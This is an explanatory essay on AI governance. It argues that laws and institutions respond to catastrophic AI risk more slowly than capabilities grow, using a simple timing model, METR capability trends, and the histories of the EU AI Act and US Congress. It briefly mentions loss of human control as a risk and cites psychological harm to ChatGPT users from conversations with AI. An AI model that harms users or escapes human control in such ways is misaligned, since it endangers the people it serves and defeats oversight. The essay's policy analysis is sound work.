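# Why social responses to catastrophic AI risk take time, and what that implies for the pace of AI development

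## The claim and its origins

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, a lasting loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale, through misuse, malfunction or conflict. Engineers can lower that risk by changing AI systems, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Societies can also lower it through laws, treaties, public decisions, norms and institutions that change the conditions under which people build and use AI. These measures are the social response to the risk.

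Some scientists, legal scholars and company heads hold that social responses to catastrophic AI risk take months or years, largely regardless of the state of the technology. If they are right, the speed of AI development itself matters for safety, because the faster capabilities advance, the less of the social response will be in place when dangerous ones arrive.

Biological weapons are one example of the risk. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

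One example of a social response is a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argues that the United States should regulate frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, much as it regulates aircraft. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to pass outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Engineers can design the tests, but only a legislature can make them compulsory, and people then have to find examiners and agree on what counts as a pass.

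### The three parts of the claim

The argument has three parts, and a reader can accept one and reject another:

1. Some of the measures that keep catastrophic AI risk low have to be social.
2. Social measures take calendar time.
3. Technical progress, including progress in AI, does not shorten that time in proportion.

The case for social measures rests mostly on incentives. A safeguard protects people only if someone installs it, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Governments face a similar choice when they suspect that other countries will not adopt comparable rules. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, make the problem worse because users can strip out the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the files. A good enough technical fix would spread by itself if the safest system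 were also the cheapest and most capable. When safety adds expense or reduces capability, someone has to make careless developers accept those losses too.

The least controversial part of the claim is that social measures take time, though people disagree about whether the delay is a fault. Amodei thinks there are often good reasons for it, because governments hold grave powers and usually should not use them in haste. When a democracy makes a law, it spends part of the time hearing from the people the law will affect. Skipping that step would make the process faster, but people would have less of an obligation to obey the result.

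The last part of the claim depends mainly on the words "in proportion". This is consistent with AI helping officials draft bills or read submissions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law takes 36 months from first study to enforcement, 12 of them spent on research and drafting. If AI made research and drafting ten times as fast, the whole process would still take about 25 months, or 30% less time, and speeding up that stage further could save at most another month or so. The overall gain depends on how much of the process consists of steps that AI cannot speed up, such as elections, negotiation between parties with opposed interests, or waiting to see whether a rule works.

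Amodei himself gives a partial counterexample. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process, and he argues that regulators could drop some slow experiments if they set standards now for accepting AI simulations instead. Some of the delay therefore comes from rules about evidence, which a society can change. The strong form of the claim still holds if the remaining delay is long compared with the pace of AI development. It applies even to diligent, competent institutions, because a well-run legislature would still need months or years to act, and frontier models would change in the meantime.

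### Earlier versions of the idea

The worry dates to *Social Change* (1922), in which the American sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a material change and the adjustment of customs, laws and institutions to it. One of his examples was the slow introduction of compensation for injured workers. Ogburn was describing societies in general, and he expected them to catch up eventually.

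David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, added a problem of knowledge in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can easily control a technology while it is new, but does not yet know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, firms, users and whole industries depend on the technology in its existing form, and changing it is slow and expensive. Passing laws faster would not solve this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, by itself, because legislators would still not know in the early years which laws to pass.

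Amodei's account of 2023 and 2024 closely fits the early half of the dilemma. He writes that Anthropic expected AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but could not tell what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Anthropic therefore backed laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, and left stricter rules for later. He reports the same problem with Anthropic's own voluntary policy. If it set a fixed list of requirements for future models, 95% of the compliance effort would probably go to things that turned out to matter very little. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave people exposed. Gathering the evidence also takes time, which adds to the delay before anyone starts drafting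 rules.

Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for the gap between the speed of technical change and the speed of law and oversight. The American legal scholar Gary Marchant is most closely associated with it. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argued that technologies were developing ever faster while the legal means of overseeing them were, if anything, slowing down, with legislation gridlocked, regulation ossified and courts moving very slowly. As a result, he argued, some problems fall under outdated rules and others under no meaningful rules at all.

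None of these three authors needed to assume a catastrophe. For most technologies, a lag does bearable damage, because people can see the harm, change the law and compensate some of the victims. Cultural lag in Ogburn's sense ends with an adjustment. The argument about AI combines this lag with a harm so large that society may have no later chance to adjust. The scale of that harm makes the argument urgent but also harder to test, since societies survived nearly all the historical cases of slow law.

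### Who makes the claim now

The most authoritative recent statement of the claim is in the *International AI Safety Report*, the work of more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems become markedly more capable from one month to the next, whereas a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Their example is rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. Such rules became outdated within a few years, as Marchant's account describes.

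The writing team ran into this problem in its own work. The first edition came out in January 2025. Before the second was due, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced an interim update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, because a yearly report could not keep up. The team did speed up its assessment, but a statute is much harder to speed up.

The report supports the claim that there is a mismatch in timing, but it makes no policy recommendations. Bengio goes a little further when he speaks for himself. In remarks in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that advances in AI still greatly outpace progress in managing their risks, and that this leaves the matter to policymakers.

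Amodei writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for systems with very high ability in most intellectual work. He judged the first policy steps of 2026 to be at least a year behind the technology. But he also saw unusual openness among policymakers and thought they might now act much faster than usual, so he did not treat the delay as fixed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by the autumn he was asking all frontier developers to slow down.

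He has a large interest in the matter. Anthropic sells frontier models, and a warning that such models will soon rival nuclear weapons in importance also implies that its product is valuable. The company backed its legislative proposals with money, and those proposals would impose costs on its competitors as well. But the rules he proposes would also let a government block Anthropic's own releases. His essay is good evidence of what one well-informed developer expects, but evidence of how long legislatures take has to come from elsewhere.

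In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) sought the views of a wider group through a policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out the range of expert opinion. They invited 203 specialists in European AI policy in April 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. In the first round, 22 respondents rated how likely it was that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps. Of these, 45% called it likely, 36% called it very likely, and 18% chose the middle of the scale. Nobody thought it unlikely.

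The result is weaker than the percentage suggests. It represents about 18 of 22 respondents, only two of whom worked in industry, and only one in seven of those invited responded. In mid-2024, they were saying what they expected over the coming decade, and such expectations are common among people who work on technology policy. One respondent called the claim that regulation lags behind innovation an old argument that is "not universally true". This respondent pointed to the European Union's data protection law and its AI Act, which legislators wrote in technology-neutral terms, and argued that regulation sets out values that new technologies must conform to.

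The objection is fair, because a general duty already in force applies to a new product without delay. But someone still has to interpret and enforce that duty, so a technology-neutral law moves part of the delay from the legislature to the regulator. In the second round, 84% of the panel as a whole rated enough resources for the enforcing authorities as important to keeping European AI rules fit for new developments, a higher share than for any other factor on the list.

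### How fast AI is moving

The size of the mismatch depends on the pace of AI, and the most widely cited measure of that pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon: the time that people typically need for tasks which an AI model completes half the time. METR records how long human experts take over a set of mostly software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

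p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a legislature took three years to pass a law, the horizon would grow about 35-fold in that time at the older rate and about 500-fold at the newer one. These multiples are simple extrapolations, and there are several reasons not to rely on them.

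On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in 2026 that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because few of its tasks took people that long. Testers need tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon to measure it. The best models had reached the 16-hour limit by May 2026, and in November METR released a new version of its tests with far longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that progress was still exponential on some tasks but that models remained weaker where the work called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

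Time horizons are also a less even measure than they appear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in human completion times changed doubling times by less than 10%. A systematic error in those completion times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

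In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, while real work is messier. He relies largely on OpenAI's internal data. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. That puts the horizon on OpenAI's own work at a few hours at most, well short of 16 hours. Naam is probably right that the benchmark overstates what AI can do in an office. But the success rate had doubled from 23% in March, and the claim about social responses requires only that AI improve quickly compared with the years it takes to pass a law.

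A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score and does not rely on human working times. Anthropic keeps its own version, which METR examined during an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express reports that METR found in November 2026 that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research.

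Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It added that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The finding still bears on whether technical progress speeds up social responses in proportion. If AI has nearly doubled the speed of AI development at one leading company, lawmaking would have to speed up as much just to keep the mismatch from growing.

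## When a response arrives in time: a simple model

A response can arrive in time even if it moves more slowly than AI, provided work on it starts early enough. A law that takes three years will be ready if people start work on it four years before they need it. Whether a slow response arrives in time depends on how fast AI is advancing and how far off the danger is when the work begins.

### The timing inequality

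A small model shows how these quantities fit together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Two levels of AI capability matter. At the warning point, a danger becomes visible enough to start a social response. At the danger point, a catastrophe becomes possible unless a response is in force. Let D be the capability distance between the two points and v the speed of progress, so that AI covers the distance in D/v months. That is the window for the response. The response lag, L, is the calendar time from the warning point until a response is in force and working. The response arrives in time if

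D / v ≥ L

Doublings are a convenient unit of distance because METR reports growth in its time horizons that way. If the distance is D doublings and capability doubles every T months, the window is D × T months.

Suppose the lag is 36 months and six doublings separate the two points, so the dangerous systems are 64 times as capable, by the chosen measure, as the ones that provided the warning. If capability doubles every seven months, roughly the average that METR found from 2019, the window is 42 months and the response arrives six months early. If it doubles every four months, closer to the pace of 2026, the window is 24 months and the response arrives a year late, even though the legislature works equally well in both cases. The break-even doubling time is six months.

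The window is similar to an older idea, the "speed of takeoff." Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described this as the time between the first AI of near-human ability and AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas, which could be decades or only days. The timing model also measures a length of time, but its start and end depend on when people start to respond and when they need to have finished.

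The inequality does not include the speed of AI progress before the warning point. Suppose AI is now ten doublings short of that point. It gets there in 70 months at the slower pace and in 40 at the faster one. If doublings take four months after that, the window is 24 months either way. A slowdown that ended at the warning point would therefore give no extra time to a response that only began there.

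The speed can also change during the window. If the first three doublings take four months each and the last three take two months each, the window is 18 months. A government that extrapolated from the pace at the time of the warning would have expected 24. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds a similar shrinkage in a more elaborate model of rival developers who agree to hold back. The window in that model is the time left to respond if one of them secretly moves ahead. In every variant that had a window, the tightest window was shorter after 24 months than at the start. A lead helps in that model because the follower must first catch up.

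### Earlier warning, shorter lag, slower progress

There are three ways to rescue a late response, one for each quantity in the inequality. In the four-month case, any of them could make up the missing year alone:

| Remedy | Change needed | Window | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning | Warning comes three doublings sooner | 36 months | 36 months |
| Shorter lag | Response takes a third less time | 24 months | 24 months |
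| Slower progress | Doublings take six months instead of four | 36 months | 36 months |

Smaller changes can also be enough when combined. The response arrives just in time if the warning comes one doubling sooner, each doubling takes four and a half months, and the lag falls to 31 months.

The table leaves out that earlier warnings are less persuasive. Three doublings sooner, systems are one-eighth as capable, so the evidence is thinner and sceptics have more reason to wait. This is Collingridge's dilemma again. Researchers could respond by producing the evidence deliberately, though this is still mostly a proposal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open questions how to set up controlled scenarios that work as convincing warnings, and which warnings would matter to which decision-makers. It also lists the question of what emergency plans AI projects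 and the American government should have ready, since such plans could shorten the lag.

Anyone who wants to shorten the lag has to decide when it starts and ends. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides the lag for robots that run on general AI models into three parts: the time it takes for deployment and its effects to become visible, the time institutions then take to start a substantive response, and the time before help reaches the affected workers or regions. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count as a substantive response, but opening a formal regulatory review does. That standard is too generous for catastrophic risk, since a review protects nobody until it leads to a rule that people obey. A government could respond promptly by Liu's measure and still have no such rule in place by the danger point.

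Developers could slow progress throughout the window or only near its end. They could stretch all six doublings from four months to six, or keep the first four at four months and stretch the last two to ten months each. Both plans give 36 months, and the second doesn't slow early progress. But that plan gives less time if the danger is closer than anyone thought. If the danger is only five doublings away, the even slowdown gives 30 months and the late one gives 26.

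Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours slowing down late for different reasons. He considers the interests of people already alive, and for them each year of delay means more deaths that advanced AI might have prevented. In many versions of his model, the best course is to develop artificial general intelligence quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. His pause mainly gives time for safety work, and a brief one would help little if a law were still two years away.

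### How much AI can shorten the response

The earlier example of a 36-month law, a third of which AI did ten times as fast, is one case of a general rule. Suppose that AI can do a share p of the response k times faster. The slow part takes L(1 − p) months and the accelerated part Lp/k, so the new lag is

L′ = L[(1 − p) + p/k]

This has the same form as Amdahl's law in computing. The computer designer Gene Amdahl thought people expected too much from machines with many processors working in parallel. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs were housekeeping, which apparently had to happen in sequence. He thought engineers might reduce that share by a factor of two on a dedicated machine, but that a factor of three was highly improbable. Even then, the housekeeping would limit the whole machine to five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded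 that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. His paper contains no equations, and the formula named after him came later.

In the six-doubling example, let p be 0.4 and k be 10. AI then compresses 14.4 months of work into about a month and a half, but the other 21.6 months remain. The lag falls to about 23 months, which just fits the 24-month window. If AI did the same work only five times faster, the response would be two weeks late.

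| Doubling time | Window | No AI help (lag 36 months) | k = 10 (lag 23 months) | Unlimited k (lag 21.6 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 42 months | In time | In time | In time |
| 4 months | 24 months | 12 months late | In time | In time |
| 3 months | 18 months | 18 months late | 5 months late | 3.6 months late |

Better tools alone cannot make the response in the bottom row arrive in time. Even AI that worked instantly would have to cover at least half of the response to fit it into an 18-month window, so people would first have to shorten or skip some of the slow steps.

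The model's result depends heavily on p, and 0.4 is a guess. A forum post, *AI's most important number has never been measured*, argues that the debate about AI and knowledge work also lacks a measured value for this share. If a quarter of the work cannot go faster, the total speedup cannot exceed fourfold, and if a tenth cannot, the limit is tenfold. There is some reason to expect a low p for new dangers. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models AI-assisted work on the assumption that AI agents take over routine subtasks while people must think through the novel ones, one after another. Its simulations show what follows from that assumption but do not test it. If the assumption is roughly right, AI will speed up renewing an old permit far more than writing the first law against an unfamiliar catastrophe.

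The same paper mentions Gustafson's law, a well-known reply to Amdahl, according to which extra computing power lets people take on larger problems in the same time. For a ministry, this could mean handling ten routine files at once instead of one file ten times faster. That would still reduce the lag where files wait in a queue, but it would not shorten the time two opposed parties need to reach a compromise.

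Regulators could also change the slow steps themselves. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) argues that computational tools are unlikely to reduce regulatory friction much unless institutions also change how they work. Software can check whether an application is eligible, but adding a "shot clock" requires a change in the law. A shot clock triggers approval, escalation or a compulsory review when an agency misses a deadline. The choice among these matters for dangerous AI, because automatic approval would speed up the release of a new model without speeding up the safety response.

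AI development also has steps that are hard to speed up. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law to scientific progress and lists physical experiments, infrastructure and proving that something is safe among the things that AI speeds up only in part. If AI could do half of the work of AI development instantly, progress would at most double. The doubling time would fall from seven months to three and a half, and the window in the example would shrink to 21 months, slightly less than the 21.6 months of the response that AI cannot shorten. So a social response falls behind if a larger share of it has to happen at human speed than of AI development. That is plausible for legislation, but the speed of AI alone cannot show whether it is true.

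### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To show what happens when technology speeds up but social responses do not, they imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925.

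On that schedule, the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission in 1926, and people walk on the Moon in 1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes of that to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's opinion about a hypothetical, but he was in a good position to judge.

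If everything in history ran ten times faster, including thought and conversation, the same events would happen in the same order and nobody would be worse off. In the timing model, the window and the lag would both shrink tenfold, so the same responses would arrive in time. The problem is what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people do not. They compare it to living through a century of ordinary technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

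In the example, a tenfold speed-up shortens the doubling time from seven months to three weeks and the window from 42 months to about four. A 36-month response would then fit only if AI took over roughly 88% of it and did that part instantly.

A faster century would also bring cures and wealth sooner, so MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that it would be worse overall. They expect AI advisers to help with forecasting, designing policy and finding agreements all sides would accept. But they doubt that even superintelligent AI would greatly shorten the years it takes to negotiate treaties or set up institutions. Officials may be slow to trust the advice, and procurement or privacy rules may keep them from using it.

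Fixed schedules cause some of the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the American approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19. The Food and Drug Administration held a key advisory meeting almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency had to give 15 days' public notice. Faster analysis could not have shortened the notice period. But people can change such rules, and the notice period would explain only about half of the wait. A fixed schedule is therefore a weaker obstacle than disagreement or distrust, which changing a rule can't remove.

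The thought experiment makes acceleration look more even across fields than it would be. The paper acknowledges that AI should speed up mathematics and software more than drug development or particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. The window would then shrink more for dangers that depend mostly on software, such as cyberattacks, than for those that also need laboratory work.

### Where the model is too simple

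The inequality treats capability as hazard. The same AI model can be far more dangerous in one setting than another, depending on who can use it, which tools it has access to and who monitors its use. Restricting access moves the danger point further away without slowing AI research, and releasing a model's files publicly brings it closer. There is also no reason to expect a single danger point on a single scale, because biological weapons and loss of control require different abilities.

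If the distance D is uncertain, the model gives a probability that a response arrives in time instead of a yes or no, but faster progress still lowers that probability. Suppose every value of D between four and eight doublings is equally likely. With a 36-month lag, the probability that a response arrives in time is about 71% if doublings take seven months, 20% if they take five months, and zero if they take four and a half months or less.

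Warnings are another weak spot, since some harms build up gradually, without a datable event. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests its proposed criteria on ten incidents. One is psychological harm from conversations with AI. OpenAI had disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This case met the criteria for escalation, although it had no discrete trigger. The harm is far from a catastrophe, but a gradual loss of human control could be just as hard to date.

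Even a disaster that everybody notices may not start a response. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hurts all the competitors alike. Because the harm falls equally on leader and follower, it cancels out when each decides whether to race. A limited disaster that makes everyone more afraid therefore changes little. It can even speed up the race if each developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's. In this model, a disaster would slow the race if it were bad enough to make governments impose liability or force the winner to share its gains. The result depends on the extreme payoffs, and real companies also face courts, customers and voters. But the model is still a good reason not to assume that the first serious accident will be the warning point.

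If the warning point is defined as the moment a response begins, an observer can always place it late enough to explain away inaction. The model is testable only if people agree beforehand on what would count as a warning and then check whether anyone acted on it.

A response can also come before any warning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes thresholds, licences and compulsory evaluations as gates that developers must pass before they are politically and legally free to scale up further. If such work has a head start of H months, the condition becomes

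D / v ≥ L − H

With a head start of 12 months, the response that was late in the four-month case arrives exactly on time. Slower progress before the warning point now helps, because it leaves more time to prepare. The earlier result that such a slowdown gains nothing holds only for societies that wait for the warning before they act. Early gates also carry a risk, because if only some countries adopt them, development may move to places with weaker oversight.

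Finally, existing rules may cover a new danger. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) compare the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems with the time needed to assess such a change and respond adequately. They point out that safeguards may still work even if the response takes longer than the interval, because existing restrictions may already apply to the new behaviour and a developer can postpone deployment until better controls are ready. Their analysis is conceptual, and they measure neither the interval nor the response time.

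Their caution fits the timing model. If important changes arrive every four months and a response takes 36 months, nine changes arrive during a single response. Those nine could be harmless if existing rules can absorb 20 such changes, or disastrous if they can absorb only two. The distance D stands for this margin. Sienicki and Sienicki add that keeping pace doesn't guarantee safety, because safeguards that start out inadequate may improve as fast as AI does and remain inadequate. For any particular danger, the lag in the inequality is only the time needed to deal with what existing rules miss, whether that takes a new statute or only a regulator's decision to apply an old one.

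## How laws are made and enforced, and where the time goes

When existing rules do not cover a danger, legislators have to write new ones, and officials, engineers and judges then have to make them work. The final vote often comes only about halfway through this process. The European Union's AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to law in force, and the last of its main duties will not apply until four years after that.

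### What each step is for

A law against a new danger usually goes through nine steps, though some overlap and a legislature can skip a few.

| Step | What the time buys | What only delays |
|---|---|---|
| Getting on the agenda | Evidence that the danger is real and existing law misses it | Waiting for a scandal to make the subject urgent |
| Drafting | Definitions that cover the danger and little else | Queues for a few specialist drafters |
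| Committee | Outside testimony, and repair of the bill's faults | Rival committees claiming the same subject |
| Bargaining | Consent from those who could block the law | Holding out for a better deal after an election |
| Vote | A public decision that people have reason to accept | Recesses and crowded calendars |
| Implementing rules | Technical detail, and comments from those affected | Reviews that overrun their limits |
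| Technical standards | An agreed way to show compliance | Too few experts for the work |
| Building a regulator | Staff who can test a model and judge the result | Late appointments and budgets |
| Court challenge | A check on unlawful rules, and certainty afterwards | Lawsuits meant mainly to postpone costs |

A week spent on hearings may expose a fault in a bill while also giving its opponents time to organise.

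Whether a delay comes from procedure or from disagreement also matters. Translators need weeks to put a European law into 24 languages, even if nobody objects to it. Disagreement has no fixed length, and it adds no further delay once it ends. Lobbying makes the two harder to tell apart, because a company can turn its objection into procedure by asking for another consultation.

### The EU AI Act

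The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by intended use, banning a few uses and imposing strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as recruitment. It contained no separate duties for general-purpose models, which can write, translate and program. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to decide what to do about a product with no single intended use.

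| Date | Event | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| 14 June 2023 | European Parliament adopts its position, with duties for general-purpose models | 25 |
| 8 December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a deal | 31 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
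| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin | 87 |

EU negotiators took about a year after ChatGPT's release to agree on rules for general-purpose AI models. Parliament wanted binding duties, while France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 for codes of conduct instead. Under the compromise, every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it. Providers of the most capable models also have to test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Disagreement caused most of this delay, and negotiators used the time to win the consent of governments that could have blocked the whole AI Act.

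The slow start had an accidental benefit. If the EU had finished the Act in 19 months, the law would have had no duties aimed at the models that now cause the most concern, and the EU would have had to start amending it at once.

The Act took effect almost eight months after the deal, although hardly anyone was still fighting over its content. In that time, lawyers checked the text, translators prepared the other language versions, and Parliament and the member states held their formal votes. The EU has since shown that it can shorten such procedural delays.

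For catastrophic AI risk, the dates for general-purpose models matter most. The duties covering these models began 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them 44 months after it. The high-risk duties, which start in 2027 and 2028, mostly concern uses such as hiring, education and border control, so using those dates to measure Europe's response to catastrophic risk would overstate the lag.

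Those later dates show how much can go wrong after a law has passed. For instance, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but an engineer needs to know how to measure accuracy and robustness and how much of each is enough. European standards bodies are supposed to settle such questions in technical documents called harmonised standards. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*.

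The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 (Euronews, 2025). The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had planned to deliver them by August 2025, but they needed part of 2026 as well because the drafts still had to go through editing, an assessment by the Commission, consultations and votes, according to a second Euronews report (2025). Smith, who writes about AI standards, gives two deeper reasons for the delay. The committee was one of the largest and most diverse in European standard-setting, and the Commission wanted standards in areas where engineers had no established practice to write down. A large committee needs time to reach agreement, but better scheduling would not have supplied the knowledge that engineers lacked.

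In October 2025 the standards bodies shortened their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in its public enquiry, the bodies would skip the formal vote that normally follows. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Part of the time saved would come from leaving comments from the enquiry, including objections, to the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus.

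The Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, its second missed deadline, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026). Several member states had still not named the bodies that would enforce the Act.

The EU therefore postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI inside regulated products. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) gives the late standards and guidance as the main reason. The standards had slipped by 14 to 16 months, similar to the length of the postponements.

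Lobbying probably contributed too. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission at first refused. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* describes the Commission's later position as a reversal in tone. Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that the standards were not ready. Lobbying and the late standards could both explain the change, because the late standards gave the Commission a respectable reason to do what the companies wanted.

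The postponement became law quickly. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission proposed the amending law, the AI Omnibus, on 19 November 2025. It took effect on 27 July 2026, a little over eight months later and six days before the old deadline. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026) shows that Parliament completed its first reading in mid-June. The remaining formalities took about six weeks, compared with more than four months for the AI Act.

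European legislators can thus change AI law in eight months when they face a fixed date and broadly agree. The law they passed mainly postponed duties, but it also banned AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. Amending a few articles is much easier than designing a whole law, so eight months is closer to the minimum for a new statute than to the usual time.

### The US Congress

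On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. By 4 December 2026, more than three and a half years later, Congress had not passed a law to limit catastrophic risk from frontier models.

Congress had several AI bills to consider. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes one that John Thune, a Republican senator, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in November 2023. A committee approved it, but it lapsed in January 2025, because every unfinished bill dies when a two-year Congress ends. In September 2026 the two were still revising it. Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, was unsure whether it would advance, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Eleven AI bills got through committee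 that summer, but none reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The broadest bipartisan proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to publish safety plans and pay for a yearly audit. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to assess their safety measures continuously. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

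The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court. The emergency power would be fast once it existed, and the summary does not make it depend on later rules. The rest of the Act would take longer. A new under secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of rules, including those for licensing the verification organisations. The next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Even if Congress passed the bill that day, the rules would not be due until July, more than four years after Altman's testimony.

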